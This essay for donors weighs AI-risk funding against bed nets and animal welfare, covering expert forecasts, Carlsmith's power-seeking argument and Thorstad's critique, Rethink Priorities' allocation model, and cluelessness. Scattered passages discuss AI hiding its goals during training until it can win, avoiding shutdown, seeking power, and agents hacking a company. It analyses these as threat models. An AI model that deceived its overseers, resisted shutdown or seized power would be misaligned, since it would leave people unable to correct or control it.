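The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) is more useful for a donor, because it gives a death toll and dates. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert said 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the medians were 5% and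 10%. In both cases half the risk comes after 2050, when many people alive today will have died of other causes.

Averaging the two cases requires a probability of rapid progress. The panel's published figure for this is unsuitable, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out, because members were asked to predict how the panel would vote in 2030. The direction in which forecasts are changing is clearer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier.

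Forecasters disagree far more about extinction. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about that risk. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The next table treats each estimate as the chance that everyone dies.

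| Who | Probability | Share of the risk $1 billion must remove to match nets |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the collaboration | 0.12% | 1.8% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.6% |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 0.07% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 0.04% |
| Worried experts in the collaboration | 20% | 0.01% |

This overstates the case for AI work where the question also covered disempowerment. It also understates the case by leaving out catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. The experts in the 2022 tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 12%, four times their figure for extinction. If AI work lowers both risks by the same proportion, counting the smaller catastrophes raises the number of lives it saves by at least 30%.

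### The dispute over power-seeking

Many of the higher estimates rest on a six-step argument by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. In his argument, it will be possible to build powerful AI agents by 2070, and there will be strong incentives to do so. Making these agents share our goals will be much harder than making them attractive to use. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and this will grow until humanity has lost control completely. That loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps hold at over 10%.

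In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, published in June 2026, the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the idea behind the middle steps. "Instrumental convergence" is the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument depends on the third claim, but most defences support only the first. Money would help with most of Thorstad's own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

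People usually support the third claim by arguing that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. For example, one system learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they will make AI systems willing to sacrifice humanity, because modern language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why.

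Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) also make a mathematical argument, using a model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. An agent that shuts down stays in one state forever, while an agent that enters a room can choose among several states. Under most shufflings, the agent can therefore reach a better reward by staying on, so most of these possible agents avoid shutdown.

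Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, while the argument needs agents that want something catastrophic. Second, the danger may be easy to fix. If designers add a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most agents will go there. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see through the trick is no longer relying on the count of shuffled rewards. Third, shuffled rewards are a poor guide to how a particular agent will behave. Someone who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if the values they place on the two acts were swapped, but it is no accident that they value helping her more.

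The last objection seems right, and it greatly weakens the theorem as evidence about carefully trained systems. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have extended the result to trained agents, but Thorstad expects many of the objections to apply to such extensions too.

The informal argument holds up better. A chatbot's refusal is weak evidence that its goals are good, because a system with bad goals could give the same answer. Shulman and Thornley describe how a capable AI might behave well in training and hide its real goal until it was strong enough to win. Thorstad grants that hidden goals are hard to detect. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face could presumably have explained why hacking a company is wrong. The hack was very far from a takeover, but it suggests that knowing the rules isn't enough to make an AI follow them.

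A donor also doesn't need to accept Thorstad's version of the third claim, that a wide range of agents would probably go that far. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some systems do, and a 1% chance of that would be a serious risk. Other dangers don't involve power-seeking AI. Jones mentions people using a data centre full of expert AI biochemists to design a virus worse than smallpox.

The paper is a good reason to lower a risk estimate that depends mainly on Carlsmith's argument, but it doesn't show that the total risk is tiny. If someone starts at 5%, attributes half of that to power-seeking and cuts that half by 90%, they end up at 2.75%, and the case for AI work loses less than half its strength.

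### From the size of the risk to the next dollar

Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion averts 1% of AI catastrophes. If they are right, AI work is about 23 times as good as nets for people alive today using the researchers' 5% risk estimate, 1.7 times as good using the superforecasters' 0.38%, and about half as good using the sceptics' 0.12%. But AI funding has grown so much since that guess that, if returns halve each time funding doubles, all three results fall by a factor of about 33, and nets do more good even at 5%.

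*prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* also arrives at $375 per life, by a different calculation. It assumes a 10% risk and that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of that risk. A commenter on the post guesses that returns would fall 10- to 100-fold, which would raise the cost to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, a range that includes the cost of saving a life with nets. The commenter concludes that ranking existential risk first probably requires valuing future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one. That is much less weight than strong longtermism gives the future, but more than this case allows. The post finds existential-risk work roughly as cost-effective as near-term work when only present people count, and adds that the ranking also depends on how much weight animals get.

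Giving AI nearly all the money is much harder to justify. In the simple model of two causes, where AI starts with a tenth of health's budget, giving AI 95% makes sense only if its next dollar does at least 190 times as much good as health's. Counting only benefits to people alive today, $1 billion would then have to lower the risk by about 0.42 percentage points, a twelfth of a 5% risk. If returns stayed that high, $12 billion would eliminate it, which is hard to believe. The present-generation case can make AI the best use of the next dollar for someone who thinks the risk is several percent and has found unusually good grants. It gives other donors a reason to take AI seriously, but it doesn't support putting AI far ahead of other causes.

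The case based on the next few decades doesn't require predictions about distant centuries, such as how many people will live in 3000 or whether a safer world will stay safe. Funders can also get some evidence within a year or two, such as whether a safety method works on new models or whether a government has adopted a rule.

The funder cannot tell from any of this how far the risk has fallen, or whether it has fallen at all. Better forecasts would help estimate the size of the danger, but the funder would still need to know what share of it $1 billion removes. The case for bed nets is uncertain too, and GiveWell (2026) warns against taking its cost-effectiveness estimates literally. But even if its estimate for nets is wrong by a factor of two, that error is much smaller than the uncertainty about AI work, where plausible estimates differ by a factor of 100 even when they assume the same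 probability of catastrophe.

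## The case for spreading resources across causes

Rethink Priorities, the research group that Davis heads, disagrees with the argument against a portfolio, under which a donor facing uncertainty that wide should still back the best guess. When it launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May, the group wrote that putting everything into one cause requires "an extremely high degree of confidence" about moral weights (how much a year of a chicken's suffering counts against a year of human life, for example), the effects of our actions, and how to treat risk (Rethink Priorities, 2026). It doesn't think anyone is entitled to that much confidence.

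Small doubts add up quickly. Suppose someone is 80% sure of their view on each of the three matters, the views are independent, and a mistake on any of them would change which cause is best. That person can be only 51% sure which cause is best. To be 95% sure, they would need to be more than 98% sure of each view. But the assumption that any mistake would change the answer is a strong one. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI is so far ahead that a donor could misjudge the value of a life-year tenfold and still rank AI first. The mistakes that matter are those that would change the ranking, and a model can help to find them.

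By Rethink Priorities' count, only 2% of effective altruism's work on priorities in 2025 compared specific options across causes. The rest either ranked whole causes or compared options within a single cause.

### How the model divides the money

The Cross-Cause Fund pools donations and distributes them to eight other funds. Two work on global health, including GiveWell's All Grants Fund, and three work on animal welfare. The other three work on catastrophic risks. Sentinel Bio funds biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy runs one fund for nuclear weapons policy and one for AI.

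1. Rethink Priorities simulates what each fund would do with extra money and puts the results in a grid of six time periods by eight risk profiles. The periods run from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead. A risk profile is a rule for turning the whole spread of simulated results into one number. The plain average is one such rule, and others trim the best results or give extra weight to harm.
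2. It defines 14 worldviews. Each has its own moral weights, a risk profile, and a weight between 0 and 1 for every time period. Each also has a credence, meaning the degree of belief that Rethink Priorities places in it, and the credences add up to 1.
3. The model scores every fund under every worldview. For one type of benefit, the score is the moral weight × Σ (effect in period *t* × weight on period *t*). To allow for an AI upheaval that ends or undermines other work, the launch inputs then cut the score of every fund except the AI one by 40%.
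4. Nine different methods of combining the worldviews each divide an assumed budget of $200 million, in steps of $2 million. After each step, the model lowers the scores of the funds that received money, because their next-best projects do less good.
5. Rethink Priorities averages the nine results, weighted by its confidence in each method.

The split that Rethink Priorities set for its *Cross-Cause Fund* on 18 May 2026 gave 46% of the money to animal welfare, including 13% to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and 54% to global health and catastrophic risks. On the fund's donor page, the group says it is less confident in how it divides money among the three catastrophic-risk funds than in the rest of the split. The first round of grants came to just over $700,000, which is tiny compared with the budgets the fund is meant to inform.

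The model has changed since the launch. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now describes six methods of combining worldviews instead of nine. Each fund now has its own multiplier in place of the single AI discount, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to make that fund's work more effective. The model also now separates doubt about whether distant effects will last from doubt about whether anyone can tell if they are good.

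### A worked example

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* goes through the calculation with data from March 2026. Donor Compass is an online tool in which donors can enter their own views. In the first case, a donor has $10 million to give and a single worldview, which counts only humans and is neutral about risk. Effects in the next five years get full weight, and the weight declines to 0.10 for effects more than 500 years away.

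GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 life-years in the first period, 910 in the second, 325 in the third, 65 in the fourth and none after the first century. With weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, these add up to about 12,900. Adding the benefits of less disability and higher incomes brings the total score to about 20,000.

The 500+ column lists around 10³² life-years for the funds that reduce extinction risk. Even a weight of 0.10 only lowers this to about 10³¹. The weight would have to fall to roughly 2 × 10⁻²⁸ before GiveWell could compete with the value in that column alone. The table shows the scores for this worldview and for one that differs only in its distrust of the most optimistic simulations.

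| Fund | Risk-neutral | Sceptical of the upside |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Lead exposure | 18,689 | 16,994 |

Under the risk-neutral worldview, the whole $10 million goes to Sentinel Bio. With $100 million to give, Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and the nuclear fund gets $40 million, because each payment to one fund makes the other slightly more attractive. The AI fund gets nothing because its score is a tenth of theirs. Both would have to lose about 90% of their value before it received any money.

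In this example, a dollar for biosecurity does ten times as much good as one for AI. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a dollar for AI did about 5,000 times as much good as one for pandemic preparedness, so the two comparisons differ by a factor of about 50,000. Rethink Priorities warns that nobody knows how to divide the total risk of extinction among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and that small changes in those shares can change where a lot of money goes. The example is therefore weak evidence that biosecurity beats AI, but someone could still accept the whole argument from astronomical stakes without putting AI first.

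The figure of 10³² life-years is also odd. At 80 years per life, it equals more than a million times as many lives as Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of how many people will ever live. It is an average over many simulations, and almost all of it comes from a few with enormous results.

### Aversion to risk and doubt about the far future

A donor who distrusts those few simulations can use the profile in the right-hand column of the table. It counts results in full up to the 97.5th percentile. Above that, a result at percentile *p* gets a weight of

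e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))

The profile gives outcomes at the 99th percentile a weight of 1% and ignores everything beyond the 99.9th. GiveWell's score falls by only about 1%, because its best simulated outcomes are close to its typical ones. All three catastrophic-risk funds fall below zero, and the $10 million goes to GiveWell.

The AI fund falls furthest, and comparing its two scores shows roughly why. The best 2% or so of its simulations add about 2.76 × 10³¹ to the average, and the rest subtract about 2.65 × 10³¹. The risk-neutral score is the small difference between them. If the net harm in the other 98% were 5% larger, the AI fund would score below zero even for a risk-neutral donor. Sentinel Bio's score is much less sensitive to such a change, since its net harm is only about 4% of its gain. The simulated harms reflect Rethink Priorities' assumptions about how often such work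 backfires, so an AI-first donor who is more optimistic about AI grants would get a very different table.

Discounting other causes more heavily because AI may upend them does little for the AI fund. Chris Leong, commenting on the launch, doubted that 46% should go to ordinary animal welfare projects when AI might soon make them irrelevant. Davis replied that raising the discount from 40% to 90% hardly increases AI's share. It probably lowers the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. In the worked example, for a donor who is sceptical of the upside, a 90% cut leaves GiveWell with a score of about 2,000, which still beats a negative number. For a risk-neutral donor, the same cut brings Sentinel Bio down to 1.12 × 10³⁰, about level with AI.

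Other forms of risk aversion can point in different directions. Rethink Priorities has studied three:

- A donor who wants above all to avoid the worst states of the world gives those states extra weight. This usually strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes.
- A donor with difference-making aversion dislikes the thought that their own gift will achieve nothing or do harm. This favours bed nets.
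- A donor averse to ambiguity is wary of acting where the probabilities are unknown. This also favours nets, since nobody has a well-founded probability that an AI grant will work.

Under difference-making aversion, a harm counts λ times as much as an equal benefit, so the last term of the formula for an intervention's value changes from 2q − 1 to q − λ(1 − q). An AI grant is then worth making only if its chance of helping is more than two-thirds at λ = 2, or more than five-sixths at λ = 5.

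Doubt about the distant future can move money in the same direction, even without risk aversion. Five of the 14 launch worldviews, which together hold 30% of the credence, give no weight to anything more than a century away. This doesn't change GiveWell's score, because all its modelled effects come sooner. The catastrophic-risk funds lose almost all of theirs, because only the lives they save within the next hundred years still count. A donor with this worldview would compare AI work with bed nets on near-term benefits, and the result depends heavily on how much a grant lowers the risk.

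Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* says that even slight risk aversion, or slight doubt about the far future, makes a more diversified portfolio more rational. Its own example doesn't support this, since scepticism about the upside moved all $10 million from one fund to another. Splitting a gift helps a risk-averse donor when each option has a decent chance of working. If two independent projects each have a 50% chance of success, backing both instead of one cuts the chance of achieving nothing from a half to a quarter. But if two grants each have a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing extinction, a donor who splits the money between them will still almost certainly achieve nothing, and one who minds that a great deal should spend it all on bed nets instead.

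### Falling returns and divided beliefs

Even a donor with no doubts should spread a large enough budget across causes, because returns diminish. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects this to matter more as the founders of AI companies give away their fortunes. According to Delo's *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, the marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise in the coming years from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. At $15,000, the donor's $10 million would save about 670 lives, fewer than the 800 present-day lives that AI work would save on Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, assuming returns to AI work hadn't fallen too.

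A small donor can ignore diminishing returns and give to whichever fund is best at the moment, but if thousands of small donors do this, they may overfund it. Rethink Priorities responds that its pooled fund lets small donors act together as one "megadonor" that accounts for diminishing returns when splitting its money.

Doubt about one's values, by contrast, can be a reason to split a budget from the first dollar. In worldview diversification, a funder assigns part of the budget to each of several moral outlooks and looks for the best grants within each part. Coefficient Giving partly follows this approach. Its main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early supporters of AI safety, but the largest share of the more than $4 billion they have given has gone to global health, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

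However, a donor who is unsure doesn't have to split their money. They can average over the uncertainty and fund only the cause that scores best. Rethink Priorities shows how much this choice affects the allocation by combining its two human-focused worldviews, with 80% credence in the upside-sceptical one and 20% in the risk-neutral one. "Credence-weighted" aggregation divides the money between the worldviews in proportion to their credences, while the rule "maximise expected choiceworthiness" averages their scores and gives everything to the cause with the highest average.

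| Budget | Credences | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M | 80% upside-sceptical, 20% risk-neutral | Credence-weighted | GiveWell 80%, Sentinel Bio 20% |
| $10M | The same | Average the scores | Sentinel Bio 100% |
| $100M | 30% upside-sceptical, 70% risk-neutral | Credence-weighted | Sentinel Bio 40%, nuclear 30%, GiveWell 30% |
| $100M | 45% risk-neutral, 40% animal-focused, 15% upside-sceptical | Credence-weighted | Animal welfare 40%, Sentinel Bio 27%, nuclear 18%, GiveWell 15% |

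Averaging the scores sends all the money to Sentinel Bio, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still vastly more than 20,000. On these scores, the money would go to GiveWell only if the credence in risk neutrality fell below about 4%. The AI fund's average score is positive only if the donor is more than 96% sure that risk neutrality is right, because its score under the sceptical worldview is so far below zero. In this case, AI does need something close to the extreme confidence that Rethink Priorities describes, though an AI-first donor would reject the inputs.

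Credence-weighted aggregation limits AI's share of the budget to the combined credence of the worldviews that favour it. Giving AI 95% therefore requires at least 95% confidence in those worldviews, however high the stakes would be if they were right.

Bargaining is a third way to combine worldviews, and the one Rethink Priorities prefers. It treats worldviews as delegates in a parliament who must agree on how to split the money. In standard Nash bargaining, the best split maximises the product of the delegates' gains, each raised to the power of that delegate's credence. Suppose one delegate with a credence of 80% values only GiveWell, and another with 20% values only Sentinel Bio. If GiveWell gets a share *x*, the product is x^0.8 × (1 − x)^0.2, which is highest at x = 0.8. Multiplying one delegate's scores by 10²⁷ scales every product by the same factor, so it doesn't change the split.

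Bargaining can also lead to compromises that a simple division would not. If both delegates thought a third fund was 90% as good as their favourite, Nash bargaining would give that fund everything. Each delegate would then get 90% of what they wanted, instead of 80% for one and 20% for the other.

### Objections and replies

Many of the inputs are guesses. The 40% AI discount was Davis's judgement after informal conversations with several people, some of them at AI labs. The estimate for cage-free campaigns, which get farms to stop keeping hens in cages, is no firmer. The researcher Laura Duffy explained it in the comments on Rethink Priorities' *cross cause fund our first distribution round*. She started with two figures for the charity The Humane League: an outside evaluator's estimate of 2 to 44 hens helped per dollar, and the charity's own figure of 2. She multiplied the charity's figure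 by 6 to 15, assuming that its campaigns also make other hens cage-free sooner, then cut the result by 70% because the next dollar probably does less good than past ones. She called the 70% "a rough guess". Averaging the two sources gave about 10 hens per dollar.

Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on such estimates, pointed out that the evaluator's figure is also an average of past spending, so it needs a cut too. Applying the full 70% cut would roughly halve the estimate. The weights on small animals matter far more. The lowest nonzero setting in the Donor Compass quiz values a shrimp's welfare at a thousandth of a human's. Grilo thinks a reasonable person could weight animals by neuron count instead, which would make it about a millionth.

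Rethink Priorities replies that donors who don't use a model still make all these guesses, but in their heads, where nobody can check them. That is a good answer to anyone who trusts intuition more than a model, since Grilo could find the missing discount only because Duffy had explained her method. But publishing a guess doesn't make it accurate, and Rethink Priorities itself says nobody should read the split as correct to the nearest percent. It was still preparing a detailed analysis of how much the result depends on each input. The general advice to spread depends less on the inputs than the percentages do, because a method that gives every worldview a share will nearly always produce a mixture.

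Nick Laing, another commenter, was more worried about who had made the judgements. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests based on their past work, and the results suggested that half had been strong advocates for animals and none had a special interest in global health. Laing didn't question the quality of the research, but he thought a team with more varied backgrounds would be better. He compared the situation to economics, where excellent scholars such as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman reached nearly opposite conclusions.

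Davis answered that these researchers were not the main contributors. The project's leader began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and Davis had started a global health charity before managing an animal welfare fund. Davis also said that people from all three cause areas had accused the group of favouring the others, and asked critics to name specific inputs that were wrong. Laing had some reason for his assumption, since Rethink Priorities tells potential supporters that the fund's team comes mostly from two named research groups, one of which he had looked at. Laing also noted that no other organisation does this work, so there is no rival model to check it against. His complaint has less force for AI, though, because he thought the team leaned towards animals and catastrophic risks, and the second of these should help the AI fund.

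A stronger objection from an AI-first donor is that bargaining gives too much to worldviews on which less is at stake. Suppose one worldview implies that a choice affects 10³¹ life-years, and another that it affects 20,000. Giving the second a share in proportion to its credence ignores what is at stake if the first is right. We usually consider how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. Someone who is 80% sure that a mushroom is safe won't eat any of it, because being wrong could kill them.

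Rethink Priorities replies that the alternative is fanaticism, in which one extreme view determines the whole budget however unlikely it is. This is a problem for averaging, and the 4% threshold in the example shows how little credence is enough to cause it. But bargaining avoids the problem by ignoring the size of the stakes, even when they really are large. The mushroom case also has a common scale, since everyone agrees how bad poisoning is. If two moral views share no such scale, it's unclear what averaging their scores would mean, and the case for dividing the money is stronger. This argument doesn't apply to the 80/20 example, because its two worldviews use the same life-years and moral weights and differ only in how they treat unlikely results.

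Rethink Priorities runs several methods, including bargaining, and averages the splits they recommend. This averaging itself divides the budget by credence. A method that would give everything to one fund determines only its own share of the money, and Rethink Priorities advises against giving any method more than half the credence. Someone who thinks averaging the scores is the correct method would say that Rethink Priorities assumes the case for spreading when it averages the splits.

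The last objection is that the model leaves out indirect effects. Grilo argued that hens kept in better conditions eat a different amount of feed, which changes how much land farmers cultivate, and so how many ants and termites live in the soil. He doesn't know whether the change is good or bad for the insects, but thinks its effect on them could easily outweigh the benefit to the hens. Duffy replied that Rethink Priorities has no framework for counting such effects consistently across all interventions, and that including them now would be speculation. The group plans to add them later.

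Grilo found it strange to exclude soil insects as too uncertain while counting effects 500 years away, and Laing would count neither. Duffy defended the difference by arguing that researchers already have ways to model extinction risk and that people at least agree human extinction would be bad. Her defence is only partly convincing, because people can agree that survival is good without knowing whether a particular grant makes it more likely, and her group's own simulations of the AI fund include enormous harms. The choice of which uncertain effects to count matters more here than most of the numbers. Counting only the first century would remove nearly all of the catastrophic-risk funds' 10³¹ points, and counting soil insects might leave Rethink Priorities unable to say whether its cage-free grants help animals at all.

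## The case that total consequences cannot be compared

Grilo's ants and termites are a small example of a general problem. Almost every gift has effects that the donor can't trace, and together these may matter far more than the intended benefit. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can say which of two gifts has the better consequences overall. If they are right, total consequences give no reason to rank AI above malaria or below it.

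The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument. Many acts change who will be born, either directly, as when someone saves a life, or by leading to other acts that do. Each new person affects others, so the effects anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. If an act's rightness depended on all its effects, we could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. We plainly can tell, so Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false.

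*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) gives the example of Johann Kühberger, who reportedly saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) rejects two replies to Lenman. One is that the effects of an act fade over time. But someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. If any of them conceives a child that day, it will almost certainly be a different child, because a different sperm will reach the egg. Everything the child does is then partly an effect of stopping, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

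The other reply is that the good and bad effects cancel out, but they do so only in part. The sum of many independent effects tends to get further from zero as their number grows. If an act has 10,000 effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total is about 80 units from zero on average. With a million effects, the average distance is about 800.

Greaves grants that we can never be much more than 50% confident that an act will turn out for the best. But to decide, we need only compare expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. We give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out and leave only the benefit to the old lady. This is simple cluelessness, which Greaves thinks is harmless.

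Greaves's reply relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle because its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, the probability that the next book off a shelf is red seems to be a half if the options are red and not red, but a tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves answers that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Medical researchers assume some version of the principle when they interpret a trial, and so does anyone who gives heads a 50% chance on an unfamiliar coin. Chappell, in *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, agrees that large unseen stakes don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. But Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves can't separate the harmless cases from the rest.

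Greaves worries about a different kind of case, in which we have some reason to think that one act's hidden effects are systematically better, some reason to think the other act's are, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. She calls this complex cluelessness, and bed nets are her main example. A child saved by a net adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years and may have children. However, parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them, and studies disagree about whether this fully offsets the lives saved. A larger population may produce more inventions, but it may also put more strain on the environment. Foreign donors who pay for health care may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it.

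The arguments that the world has too many people don't mirror the arguments that it has too few, so we can't assume that the two sets balance.

### Maximality and the usual rankings

Greaves and Mogensen both explore the idea that, when evidence is this mixed, a rational person holds a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. An option then has an imprecise expected value, with one figure for each assignment. Under a rule called maximality, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment. An option is permissible if no alternative is better in this sense.

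Suppose an AI grant saves 10,000 lives if it helps and causes 10,000 deaths if it backfires, and the evidence is consistent with any probability of helping from 40% to 70%. Bed nets save 2,000 lives, not counting their long-run effects. A third option is the same AI grant with a small improvement that saves 500 more lives whether the grant helps or backfires.

| Probability that the AI grant helps | AI grant | Improved AI grant | Nets |
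|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2,000 | −1,500 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 2,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| 70% | 4,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 |

Nets are better than the AI grant at 40% and worse at 70%, so neither is better overall. They aren't equally good either. If they were, the improved grant, which saves 500 more lives, would be better than nets, but it is still worse at 40%. Nets and the AI grant are therefore incomparable. The improved grant is better than the plain one, even though their ranges overlap, because it is better in every row. If the donor could narrow the probability to between 65% and 70%, both AI grants would be better than nets.

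Mogensen applies maximality to a choice that most effective altruists find easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a critically ill child an experience, such as being Batman's sidekick for a day. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a life for less. But donating to either charity also changes the probability of human extinction very slightly, and nobody knows in which direction. On one of Bostrom's estimates, changing that probability by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point matters more than a billion lives. Mogensen therefore thinks some reasonable probability assignment favours Make-A-Wish. If so, maximality does not require an impartial donor to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

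The huge future populations that make AI work look so valuable also cause this problem, because with so many people at stake, a tiny unknown side effect can outweigh thousands of lives. Mogensen expects the problem to extend to AI work itself. He says there is no good evidence that efforts to shape the far future achieve their aims, and that none is coming, so donors rely on intuitions that have a poor record when tested.

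He claims less than his title suggests. He can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must spread so widely, and appeals to intuition instead. He argues only that we can't rule out maximality, and he is inclined to believe that the usual rankings are true. But he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain we are.

Other rules also have drawbacks. A donor who judged each option by its worst assignment would choose the nets in the example, but Mogensen denies that rationality requires this pessimism. Another rule permits an option only if it is best on at least one assignment. That might exclude Make-A-Wish, since anyone who thinks nets cause harmful population growth should fund family planning instead. It might also exclude nets, if some other long-run project always does better.

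### The unawareness argument

The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni gives another reason for doubt, which he calls unawareness. Greaves's donor knows the important considerations but can't weigh them, while DiGiovanni's donor hasn't thought of some of them and pictures others too vaguely to say how good or bad they would be.

He developed the argument in a series of posts in 2025. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary that shares its title with Greaves's paper, reduces it to three premises and a conclusion:

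- The normative premise is about what justifies preferring one act to another for the sake of its total consequences. We need grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner, who could add up every possible consequence, would give that act the higher expected value. A rule of thumb isn't enough unless we can say why it tracks total consequences.
- The conceptual premise is that if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such grounds for either act. It has two parts. We shouldn't give acts precise expected values, and we shouldn't always force ourselves to make a best guess about which is better, even an informal one.
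- The empirical premise is that our understanding really is that coarse, for any pair of acts.
- The conclusion is that we aren't justified in preferring any act to any other because of its total consequences.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adapts expected value to this situation. He begins with the broad possibilities we can name, such as a takeover by misaligned AI, and adds a catch-all for everything we haven't thought of. Each possibility covers many specific futures. After a takeover, for example, the AI might fill the universe with paperclips or leave humans 1% of it. Suppose the first outcome is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. If we can reasonably put the probability of the first anywhere from 20% to 80%, the takeover's expected value is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. DiGiovanni computes an act's expected value on every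 reasonable assignment of probabilities, then applies the same test as maximality.

He gives two reasons why the resulting ranges should be very wide. First, the ideas that occur to us are a biased sample. People who want to act may notice reasons for acting, and everyone depends on what their friends happen to discuss. It isn't clear how far to correct for this, or even in which direction. Second, more detailed categories don't remove the vagueness. Someone deciding whether to campaign for the welfare of AI systems can separate futures in which AI sentience is easy to detect from those in which it is hard, but they must still judge whether public sympathy for AI would prevent cruelty on a vast scale or help a dangerous system escape control.

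DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide a person who has no idea which act has the best total consequences, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He also argues that people who reject the argument should say which premise they reject, because the answer affects what they should fund. One way to reject the normative premise is to set aside the consequences one is clueless about, which is called bracketing and arguably favours near-term causes. Anyone who instead insists on a best guess about all consequences has to include the strange ones, such as how a human civilisation would treat aliens.

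### A model of an AI safety project

DiGiovanni's main worked example is AI control, meaning methods for keeping an AI system from doing serious damage even if it has bad goals. He assumes that the future will soon settle into one of four states and that work on AI control matters only by changing their probabilities. The net effect is then the change in each state's probability multiplied by that state's value, added up over the four states.

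| Future | Change in probability, in percentage points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI locks in its values and settles space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Fairly benevolent humans do so | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Fairly malevolent humans do so | Whatever makes the four changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The ranges include harm because control work could make AI companies complacent, speed up the technology, or draw people away from better projects. It might also intensify a race that ends in a war with new weapons. The values overlap because DiGiovanni doesn't assume humans would run the universe better than AI. Humans might reflect less before fixing their values, or cooperate less with other civilisations.

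In the first case he calculates, control work lowers the chance of the rogue future by 2 percentage points. Of these, 1 goes to the benevolent future, 0.9 to "anything else" and 0.1 to the malevolent future. If the rogue future has a value of 0.7, the benevolent future 2, "anything else" 0 and the malevolent future −0.2, the net effect is −0.014 + 0.02 + 0 − 0.0002, or +0.0058. If the benevolent future's value is 0.2 instead, the net effect is −0.0122. He builds two more pairs of cases in the same way.

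| What differs within the pair | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the benevolent future | 2.0, net effect +0.0058 | 0.2, net effect −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of the rogue future, offset by "anything else" | Down 0.5 points, net effect +0.0005 | Up 0.5 points, net effect −0.0045 |
| Where 0.2 points taken from the rogue future go | All to the benevolent future, net effect +0.0010 | A fifth to the benevolent future and the rest to "anything else", net effect −0.0003 |

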